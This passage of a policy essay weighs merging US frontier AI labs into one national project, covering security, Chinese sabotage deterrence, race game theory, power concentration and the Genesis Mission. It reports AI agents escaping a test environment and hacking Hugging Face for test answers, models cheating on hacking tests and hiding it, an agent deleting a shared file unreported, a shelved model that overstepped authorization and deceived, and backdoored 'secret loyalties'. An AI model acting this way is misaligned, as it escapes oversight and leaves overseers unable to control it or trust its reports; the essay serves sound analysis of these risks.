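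Outsiders can't tell exactly how secure each lab is. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard didn't cover states that specifically targeted the company, which would put Anthropic around level 3. That September, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) called security at most labs "remarkably lax."

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns forms of theft other than stealing model weights. In January a jury convicted the Google engineer of economic espionage. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this kind of copying. The five labs could prevent it by refusing to sell their best models, whether or not they merged.

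The labs may also have to guard against their own models. In August OpenAI published a technical report on a hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Rendall and colleagues cite it among their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. A model that does that inside a lab could defeat defenses built to stop people.

### One vault or five?

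China needs to steal only one good model, so five labs give it five chances. If each lab has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With a single lab and the same defenses, it would be 20%. A single project would also have more money for security than any of the five labs has now, and better access to the government's experts.

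A single project would be a more valuable target for theft, because someone who broke into it would find the methods of all five labs in one place. Forethought expects it to provoke more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defenses were ready. A big enough project could even be easier to break into than the separate labs, because some risks grow with the number of people and buildings. The spies at Los Alamos, for example, were employees with security clearances, and a larger project would have more cleared employees.

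Hadshar and Davidson don't see why the government couldn't protect several labs, though they say they aren't security experts. Much of what it can offer costs little more for five labs than for one. Counterintelligence officers can send every lab the same warning about a recruiter, and engineers can develop a secure chip once. Guards and isolated networks do cost more at five companies, but the government could require the labs to pay for those. State protection could matter more than the number of labs. Suppose it cut each lab's annual risk of theft from 20% to 5%. The chance of at least one theft in a year would fall from 67% to 23%, about the same as the 20% to 25% assumed for a single project facing heavier attacks.

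A merger could also make security worse at first. Pooling compute means running the project's models in many data centers, some of which belong to cloud companies, and each site that holds the weights is another place to steal them. The Harrises warn that existing data centers contain Chinese components that could allow spying or sabotage. They want a new site with security designed in from the start, but a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Until then, the project would have to choose between using the extra chips to move faster and staying isolated for security.

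Forethought's best guess is that one project would do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China. A criminal gang that can't get past better defenses will give up, but China has the skill and the motive to try harder. Better security would still be worthwhile if it kept dangerous models from terrorists, though it would do little to widen America's lead over China.

Better security can be worth as much as extra speed. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, China has a 50% chance of stealing the leading model, and a theft would wipe out the lead. The expected lead is then 3.5 months. Halving the chance of theft raises it to 5.25 months. To match that through speed alone, the United States would need to pull another 3.5 months ahead, which is most of what a merger is likely to gain.

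### China's answer

Forethought thinks an American merger might well prompt China to merge its own labs, and that China might do so more quickly and efficiently. Merging also saves more time for a country whose compute is growing more slowly. By the formula used for the American labs, the same merger gains nine months if compute grows fivefold a year and 14 months if it grows threefold. If American compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute threefold, and both countries merged their labs equally well, the American lead would shrink by five months. China's actual gain is uncertain, because outsiders know little about how Chinese companies divide their chips.

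Like Chan and Luong, Rendall and colleagues see no obvious sign in China's public words or behavior that it is racing toward superintelligence. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. An American national project would be a much clearer sign that the United States is racing.

Chinese leaders might also try to stop the project, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory around this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt founded SCSP. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025, and soon afterward left to lead Meta's superintelligence lab.

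They argue that no great power would sit still while a rival built something that could defeat it permanently. It would sabotage the project first, starting with quiet cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centers if those failed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear war. They describe an American Manhattan Project as a bid for monopoly and think its supporters wrongly assume that China would accept defeat, or the risk of a runaway superintelligence, without trying to prevent it. (Two months earlier, Schmidt's own think tank had asked for American plans to sabotage other countries' weaponized AGI, so the idea that states would do this to one another isn't far-fetched.)

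Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give several reasons to doubt that it would. AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Sabotage might fail, because the victim can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere. It might also start a war. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Governments also regard training AI as normal and bombing data centers as outrageous. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could do the opposite of MAIM by hardening its project, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation, although they admit this would be risky.

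Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a country that stops its AI program because of a threat loses about as much as if the threat had been carried out, so it may as well keep going. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, worried that a rival might not have time to notice and act. Once AI systems were improving themselves without human help, the dangerous stage might last only days or weeks.

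Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections expect this stage to last months to years. They also think a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves is a usable red line. They don't think the line has to be exact. Washington has never specified which attacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. And threats of sabotage could be useful even if they didn't stop a determined country, because it would have to spend time and money on protection.

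The critics are probably right that MAIM wouldn't be as stable as nuclear deterrence. But sabotage could erase a merger's advantage even without stable deterrence or missile strikes. If merging gained the US four months and China had an even chance of delaying the project by eight, the expected gain would be zero. Quiet cyberattacks on cooling systems or training data might be enough to cause such a delay. Five labs with different software and separate sites would be harder to stop all at once. On the other hand, China might be more cautious about attacking a US government project than about hacking a company.

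Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if the other side's AI was visibly improving itself. The merged project would also be closest to its goal at that stage.

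### Is the race self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if two of the assumptions behind the case for racing are true, racing is a terrible idea. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do.

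Their argument implies that better security would help an American project keep its lead but make a Chinese attack more likely. If China can spy on the project successfully, it keeps up and the lead disappears. If it can't, it faces permanent defeat and has good reason to attack before the project finishes.

They see only three ways a US project could avoid a Chinese attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that size would be visible from its construction, electricity use and hiring. China might also hold off because it thought it could still win, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. The long lead that supporters of a merger want would therefore make an attack tempting.

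The first way out of the dilemma is stronger than Katzke and Futerman allow. The United States might want a lead as insurance in case China starts racing later, and on present evidence China hasn't started. But merging the labs would be one of the surest ways to make it start. The dilemma is also too simple, because spying can succeed in part. Chinese leaders who had stolen some secrets but not others might be too unsure of their position to risk a war.

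Katzke and Futerman also deny that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing no matter what the other does. They think a race is likely enough to cause war, loss of control over AI or the end of democracy that each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with made-up payoffs, shown here with the American payoff first.

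| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. If p is the probability that China holds back, the United States should hold back when 10p is more than 2p + (1 − p), which means p is above one in nine. A very imperfect inspection system could give that much confidence, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement needs only modest verification. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

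The result depends heavily on the 0, the payoff for holding back while the other side races. Katzke and Futerman assume that falling under a rival's complete control is among the worst things that can happen to a state, but they score it only one point below a race between both sides. If that payoff is −50, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that China will too, which would require very good inspectors. And if American leaders think they could win alone at little risk, and value that at 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, because racing is better for them whatever China does.

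A merger would affect both sides' estimates of p. Chinese officials would probably take it as proof that the United States had decided to race, and in this model their best response would be to race too. But one project might make an agreement easier to keep. A president who controlled it could order a halt and show inspectors one program instead of five. With separate private labs, he would first need the legal power to stop all of them. This would help only if the president wanted an agreement, and Trump has rejected the idea.

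## Would one project make catastrophe or a seizure of power less likely?

A president who could halt the country's only frontier project could also decide what it built and who used it. A merger therefore has a reasonable chance of reducing the risk that people lose control of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. But it would probably increase the risk that a few people use AI that obeys them perfectly to take power and keep it.

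### Fewer attempts at something dangerous

The labs' safety policies give some support to Aschenbrenner's fear that rivals wouldn't dare to slow down. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a similar clause in Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was pulling ahead. Each clause makes some sense by itself, since a careful lab that falls far behind has little influence, but together they let the least careful lab set the standard for everyone.

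A single project could set its thresholds for stopping without worrying that a domestic rival would benefit. There would also be fewer separate attempts to build a dangerous system. Suppose each lab has a 1% chance of losing control of a system through its own mistake, and a flaw in the methods they all use has another 1% chance of causing a disaster. With five labs, the chance that something goes wrong is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. With one lab, it is about 2%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much a merger could help. In this example, the merger would increase the total risk only if the merged lab were almost five times as likely as an ordinary lab to lose control through its own mistake.

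That could happen. Pooling chips would let the project build dangerous systems sooner, secrecy would hide its mistakes from outsiders, and political pressure to beat China might be as strong as the pressure the separate labs had felt from their rivals. The government could also reduce the risk without a merger. In the example, if regulation cut each lab's own risk by three quarters, the total for five labs would fall to 2.2%, about the same as for one project without such rules. Forethought thinks it is pretty feasible to regulate away the worst effects of domestic racing, though it admits that good regulation is hard in such a young field.

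The risk also depends on how much damage follows a mistake, not only on the number of attempts. If an AI system escapes and nobody can stop it, one mistake is enough, so fewer attempts are better. But a less capable system might do damage in proportion to how many people rely on it. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that makes it sabotage certain kinds of code. If five separately developed lineages were in use, four fifths of the country's programmers might be using a model without the flaw, and some of them would notice the sabotage. With a single lineage, every copy would have the flaw, including the copies that check other copies' work. This matters more as AI takes over the labs' own research, because the model being tested and the model grading it would come from the same lineage.

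Barnett and Scher think that centralizing development might also make it easier to halt later, because the government would have fewer organizations to coordinate. But the government's leaders would still have to want a halt, and they might not if they had merged the labs to win a race.

### Labs that stopped anyway

A lab in a close race can still choose caution and hold back a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on telling users what it had done. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in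 internal tests, as The Wall Street Journal had reported. OpenAI could hardly have thought it was safely ahead, since Anthropic's best model scored one point higher than GPT-6 Astra a month later.

However, OpenAI gave up little by holding the model back. It already sold GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons not to release it. The decision was also about release, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a powerful enough model could do catastrophic harm during training or while its developers were using it privately. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but she used the phrase "extremely high bar" only for the ones it ships.

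OpenAI's behavior in August is better evidence, because it paused some training as well as delaying a product. In July, a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it then paused some frontier training for two weeks, isolated its training systems better and expanded its monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

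But OpenAI stopped after an accident, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company didn't learn of the hack until a week after it happened. Outside pressure may also have helped. TechSpot notes that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down.

These episodes show that competing labs can stop, at least for a few weeks when the problem is obvious, but they can't show what a merged lab would have done. With no domestic rival to take its customers, it could have shelved a model more easily. On the other hand, anyone who wanted something better than GPT-6 Astra that October could buy Claude. If the country's only lab had shelved its only new model, every customer and the Pentagon would have had a reason to press for its release. A senator can also threaten a private company more easily than a secret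 national program that his own party may have voted for, and Congress barely supervised the Manhattan Project.

The labs might get some of the benefits of a merger by agreeing on when to stop development. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to develop safety standards with rival labs, with or without the government's help, and to support international rules on when development should slow or stop. If the labs could make such promises binding without breaking antitrust law, the case for merging them to reduce racing would be much weaker.

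### Do the labs' models share the same flaws?

Separate AI lineages protect people only if they don't all fail in the same way. Two sets of tests in 2026 give rather different impressions of whether they do.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks in July. All five cheated, in ways such as searching the internet for existing solutions or attacking systems that weren't part of the task, and most wouldn't admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reports that the models cheated in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). This looks like a shared flaw. If so, keeping both companies' model lines would give little protection from it, though the test included no models from other companies.

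The security startup Gray Swan tested a wider range of models on more ordinary tasks and published the results in December in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each model went through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives results for five of the 20 models, using additional figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

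| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Both sides of the merger debate can use these results. With a range this wide, a government that merged the labs around the wrong model family would spread that family's bad behavior to everyone. It might choose a family for its capability, or for the company's willingness to work with the military. But if the main danger comes from the least careful developer, competition leaves that developer's models on the market, while a merged lab could retire them and use OpenAI's training methods for everything. The UK institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, so this might work.

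Google's two models differ from each other almost as much as models across the whole field do. So putting all the researchers in one company wouldn't guarantee that its models behaved alike, and some of the variation in the table doesn't come from having separate labs.

Deleting a colleague's file is also very different from escaping human control, though there is some evidence of a connection. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a similar view of the Gray Swan results. But a model might also score well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Gray Swan reduces but doesn't eliminate this problem by keeping its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

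Gray Swan could also test a single project's model, if the project allowed it, but the result would be harder to interpret. A cheating rate of 8% looks mediocre when a rival's is 0.8%, but without a rival it might look like the best anyone could do. The ranking also gives Google and SpaceXAI a commercial reason to improve, although it is too new to know whether they will.

### How one project would concentrate power

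Forethought's main objection to a single project concerns people more than machines. It describes several ways in which merging the labs would concentrate power.

Merging the labs would end the competition between them. The project would have more chips and researchers than any lab has now, and fewer people outside it would know enough to expose wrongdoing. Rivals also push a lab to make AI that serves its users, so without them the project could more easily make AI that favored its own interests.

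The public would probably also have worse access to AI. A company with competitors has to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, or somebody else will. A single project could keep its best models to itself, leaving newspapers, courts, opposition parties and state governments with weaker ones. Competition doesn't guarantee access either. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos to about 50 companies. Worse access would matter much more if AI eventually did most of the country's skilled work.

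The project would also be closer to the President, who has limited time and can involve himself much more deeply in one project than in five. It would gain the state's money, intelligence and legal powers, and neither the project nor the state would be independent enough to restrain the other.

All this would make a coup easier, especially if the AI took part. Forethought worries about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to work normally for everyone but secretly serves a few people. Someone with enough control over training could add examples that teach the model to recognize a particular person and help them at a critical moment. Nobody could find this loyalty simply by reading the model's billions of weights. If the model then helped to train its successor, it might pass the loyalty on. A government that later used these models to guard its computers, fly its drones and look for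 disloyal officials would give that person most of what a coup needs.

The UK tests suggest that a secret loyalty would be hard to find. The models didn't always admit to cheating, and reading their written reasoning didn't reveal every case. A deliberately hidden loyalty would presumably be harder to detect than cheating. Independent experts would have the best chance of finding it, but a merger would leave fewer of them, and fewer unaffected models to use in the search.

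### Presidents and chief executives

Aschenbrenner argues that private control of superintelligence is more dangerous than government control. In his view, courts and generals could still restrain a president, but a chief executive with an AI workforce could do without human staff.

The argument about chief executives is right, but it also applies to presidents. A general's refusal matters because the president needs soldiers, and soldiers follow generals. If AI flew the aircraft and ran government departments, a president would need fewer people, and the AI could be trained not to refuse orders. Judges could still rule against the president, but they would depend on others to enforce the ruling. An order from an elected president also looks lawful at first, so people might be slower to resist it than an order from a chief executive.

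Aschenbrenner also mostly compares the government with a single company that has no serious rival. Today, a chief executive planning a coup would face four other labs with fairly similar AI, as well as the government. Aschenbrenner's comparison would be much stronger if one lab pulled far ahead, perhaps because it automated its research first. The other labs might then be no obstacle, and government control of the leading lab could well be safer than private control.

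Forethought shares this fear and suggests several ways to hold back a leading lab without merging it. Outsiders could oversee what it trains and how it uses its models. The law could require it to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more chips. If the compute in large training runs grows fivefold a year and better methods triple its effect, a tenfold gap is about 10 months, by the formula used for pooled chips. As long as the leader obeyed the rule, the other labs would never be much more than 10 months behind.

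Selling weights would make them easier to steal, and 10 months might be too long if AI were improving itself quickly. But unlike a merger or an unregulated race, these rules would leave some power with people outside the leading lab.

### A project that does only the first stage

Forethought's hybrid design is meant to limit the central project's power. The project would do only pre-training and safety tests, and it would share models close to its best with competing companies. This would preserve much of the public's access to AI and keep skilled people employed outside the project, but one authority could still decide when to start the next big pre-training run.

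But a flaw or secret loyalty in the shared model might survive in every company's product. The companies could look for it, with better access to the weights than today's outside testers have. They would also depend on the project for their next model, though, which would give them a reason to temper their criticism.

A lot would depend on what "close to its best" meant. If AI did a decade's worth of research in a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, a three-month delay would put the companies behind by two and a half years of research at the old pace. The project's leaders could truthfully say they were sharing a very recent model and still have a decisive advantage over everyone else.

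The race might also just move to a later stage of training. Labs now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The large training run that OpenAI held back until August 28 used reinforcement learning. If private companies could do as much of it as they liked, they would keep competing over the stage at which models learn to act on their own and sometimes to cheat. But if the project took over that stage too, it would have little reason to stay small.

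Forethought also mentions financial limits. Congress might forbid the project to make a profit, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These are sensible precautions against a project that behaves like an ambitious corporation, but they would do less to restrain one that already had the President's support.

### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her safety features for a project under direct government control, but she takes no position on whether the government should create one. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would be legally binding. Before the project could train a model on a larger scale, use it for its own research or give it new permissions, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. The project could proceed only if a supermajority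 of the board agreed.

The nuclear industry already works somewhat like this. Designers of American reactors have to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a comparable case for AI much more advanced than today's. So if the project followed her rules, it would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

She would also let any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger ask for a training run to be stopped, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. One designated colleague would carry out the request, and would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to talk people out of such decisions. A short pause would need nobody else's approval, but longer ones would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally the board. The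 President could also order a halt at any time.

Someone with a less urgent worry could take it to a panel of experts from outside their chain of command. Another person could present the complaint to keep the objector anonymous. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in whether to go ahead, since people who want a project to continue tend to find its risks acceptable. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check that everyone followed the rules.

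These are good rules, and several of the procedures would be worth requiring at the private labs too, but they deal mainly with misalignment. Hastings-Woodhouse says that the concentration of power needs serious attention but leaves it outside her report. She limits her board to technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful itself, and leaves strategic decisions to others. But a model that did exactly what the President asked could pass every technical test and still be very useful in a coup, so someone outside the board would have to stop him from misusing it.

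### Would the limits hold?

Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. A company that faces competition has to sell its models to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its models only because a rule required it to, and the government could change the rule.

Recent firings at the government bodies that Hastings-Woodhouse uses as models give some reason for concern. Her board would be chosen roughly as presidents now choose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with the Senate confirming each member. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the commission's members, Christopher Hanson, who said the dismissal violated existing law. That January Trump had also fired about 17 inspectors general in one night. A federal judge later ruled that those firings were unlawful but did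 not reinstate the inspectors. A president who wanted to proceed with a dangerous training run could try to fire members of an AI board too, and the run might finish before a court ruled.

Scientists inside the Manhattan Project had even less influence. Four physicists advised the Interim Committee, a civilian group that considered how to use the bomb, but the committee didn't have to follow their advice. Other scientists on the project wrote a report and a petition opposing the bomb's use on Japan, but neither had any effect. Hastings-Woodhouse cites this as a reason to give the experts in her proposal full membership and binding votes. That would help, though in a supposed race for superintelligence they would face at least as much pressure as the Manhattan Project scientists did.

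Limits are more likely to hold if breaking them requires other people's cooperation. If four companies already have good models and enough chips to run them, the project can't cut off the public just by changing a policy. It would have to take the models back. A published risk estimate is harder to undo than a promise to publish one. By contrast, a board vote, an audit or a ban on lobbying works only while officials respect it. The pre-training design limits the project fairly well at first, because the companies keep the models they have received. But it weakens if the project stops sending new ones, since old models go out of date within months.

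Limits would also be easier to impose at the start, when the project still needed money from Congress and staff from the labs. Once it had its own income and AI that could do the research, it would need both much less. So if the government merged the labs first and left the rules for later, it would probably be too late to impose them.

### Two judgments from 2025

Forethought's overall view, last updated in March 2025, is that it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralizing would probably be net bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. It doubts that a merger would greatly reduce the danger of misaligned AI. It expects regulation and competition over safety to make separate projects less dangerous than they might look, and it expects a merger to provoke China.

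Forethought says it could be wrong, for example if regulation fails to restrain the separate labs or if someone designs a single project that is hard to abuse. It also puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimate. A reader who thinks the chance is 50% could accept everything Forethought says about coups and still want one project, if it would make misalignment much less likely. But Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is bigger than the difference between one project and several, so it would rather improve whichever arrangement the country ends up with than push for a merger.

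Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more worried about misalignment. They think building superintelligence soon would, by default, lead to a loss of control. They rated the risks of four possible futures, as shown here.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
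| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs with little government involvement | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A national project does better than private labs at keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. It does worse on war and on "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent dictatorship. It does no better on loss of control. Barnett and Scher think alignment might be so hard that the project would fail however it was organized, or it might be solvable and the project could still fail because it rushed the work.

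The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments, not measurements, and they apply to a project in which the government races to superintelligence and uses it to dominate other countries. A merged lab that moved slowly and shared its models might deserve better ratings. Barnett and Scher suggest that a national project could at least aim for a specific strategic capability, which might not require AI as intelligent and dangerous as superintelligence. They would also like it to be ready to change course and work on the technology for enforcing a worldwide halt.

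Two groups that disagree sharply about how likely AI is to escape control both advise against a national race, for different reasons. Forethought would rather keep several projects and regulate them. Barnett and Scher think private labs with little regulation are also extremely unsafe, and they want governments to be able to stop all of them. They give even the halt they favor only a middling rating for lock-in, because whoever enforced it would need control over the world's AI chips, which they consider a major risk of authoritarian control in itself.

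## What does the Genesis Mission pool, and what does it leave apart?

The Genesis Mission is a US national AI program that its founders compare with the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and within a month four of the five frontier labs had signed agreements to work on it. If the government were slowly assembling a single AGI project, the first signs would probably appear there.

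### What Trump ordered

In his order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump describes "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Mission's goal is narrower than that comparison suggests. It is supposed to speed up scientific discovery by applying AI to problems in fields like fusion power, biotechnology and computer chips. The order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

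Energy Secretary Chris Wright runs the Mission within his department. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, Wright's under secretary for science and a former head of IBM's research division, directs the Mission. The order gives none of them the power to tell a company what to train.

Trump told Wright to build an American Science and Security Platform, which would connect federal supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Suppose a team wants an alloy that can survive inside a fusion reactor. A model trained on decades of federal test results generates 1,000 candidates. AI agents simulate them on a supercomputer and pick the best 20, and a robotic lab makes and tests those. The results go back into the data, so the model's next candidates should be better.

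The order leaves most of the terms for sharing to Wright. He must write standard agreements for using data and sharing models, and set policies on protecting trade secrets and on who owns and licenses inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. Outside partners must follow the rules on classified information, privacy and exports, and Wright must vet anyone who wants access. In March 2026 a group of experts was still working out how to do the vetting, according to the slides in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026).

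The trade-secret policy matters most for a merger. In a merged lab, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to explain their training methods to each other, but companies can join the Genesis Mission on the understanding that they won't have to.

### Twenty-four separate agreements

On December 18, 2025, representatives of 24 technology companies met Wright, Kratsios and Gil. It was the first official meeting about the order, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025). The same day, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Of the five frontier labs, only Meta was missing from the list.

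The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which normally describe the parties' intentions without binding them. Some signatories had done no more than express interest when the department asked for ideas. Others already had projects under way with the department or its national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

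Anthropic is an example of the second group. It had already worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons, on a classifier that flags risky nuclear content, and had introduced Claude at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Anthropic described its Genesis agreement as a wish to expand these arrangements, and still referred to "potential future arrangements". So the Mission was at first partly a new name for existing work.

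The department also promised that any products made for the Mission would be "architecture-agnostic". It didn't define the term, but it probably means that scientists' software should work with whichever company's chips or models they choose. That would reassure signatories such as AMD, Nvidia, Intel, Cerebras and Groq, which design rival AI chips. A merged project would do roughly the opposite, choosing one model lineage and putting everyone to work on it.

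A consortium launched in February 2026 gives members a place to meet. By July it included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA sites, and 41 members from outside government (Department of Energy, 2026). By November it had about 70 participating organizations. Its working groups cover data standards, computing, robotics, and the development and testing of AI models. The group on AI models is the closest the Mission comes to having rival labs work on models together, but those models are for science.

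### What each partner shares

**Supercomputers.** The national laboratories already had some of the world's fastest machines, including Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois. Genesis connects these and adds new ones, starting with Lux, which the department built with AMD and brought online in less than a year. Two more, Equinox and Solstice, come from a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Research teams, national laboratories and approved companies can get access through the platform.

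These machines are small by the frontier labs' standards. When Nvidia announced Solstice in 2025, it said the machine would have 100,000 of its Blackwell chips. Each is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so Solstice would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. That is a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and less than the computing power of the single data center that Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI.

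The Genesis Mission pools scientific data that the government has and the labs don't. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists what each agency will provide. The Department of Veterans Affairs will use health records, genetic data and the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models that spot disease early. NASA has more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The terms for using the data will have to differ a lot, because veterans' medical records and measurements from nuclear weapons tests need more protection than pictures of galaxies.

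Much of this data isn't ready to use. Gil said in an interview marking the Mission's first year that making the government's old datasets "AI-ready" would still take a huge amount of effort (Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

**Company models.** Scientists use the companies' models through the department's Model Access Gateway. They choose a model and generate a key, a code that lets their software send questions to the model, without negotiating a purchase. The same chemist could use both Claude and Gemini. The labs' other customers use models over the internet in the same way, but here the government arranges the access and the companies donate much of the usage.

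In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Nvidia promised $1 billion, spread over five years, and AMD promised $500 million. OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. These three labs account for about a fifth of the total, and neither Meta nor SpaceXAI was among the 11. Anthropic's $150 million is less than a day of its revenue at that month's rate. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and a scientist who gets used to a model may become a paying customer.

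**Staff.** FedScoop reports that national laboratory employees and the department's Office of Science do most of the daily work. The companies contribute advice. Anthropic, for instance, offered scientists support from its engineers. SEMATECH's members went further and lent their own engineers to the consortium.

**Weights and algorithmic secrets.** The department lists the companies' contributions as computing, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships, some direct funding and access to models. The list doesn't include the models' weights, their training data or the labs' methods. The order provides for agreements to share models, but these seem to be mainly for specialized scientific models that the Mission's own teams develop.

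Genesis therefore fails both parts of the test for a merger. No single organization decides what the labs train, and each lab still has its own lineage of models. The Mission may even increase the number of models, since its teams are training new ones for areas such as fusion and the power grid. The gateway also gives the labs another place to compete, because a scientist who can switch models with a new key will tend to use the best one.

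### Deadlines and results

The order set a series of deadlines, counted in days from November 24, 2025.

| Due | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges | The department published 26 on February 12 |
| February 22 | Identify available computing resources | The department had a public list by late March |
| March 24 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more | Unclear |
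| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories | Unclear |
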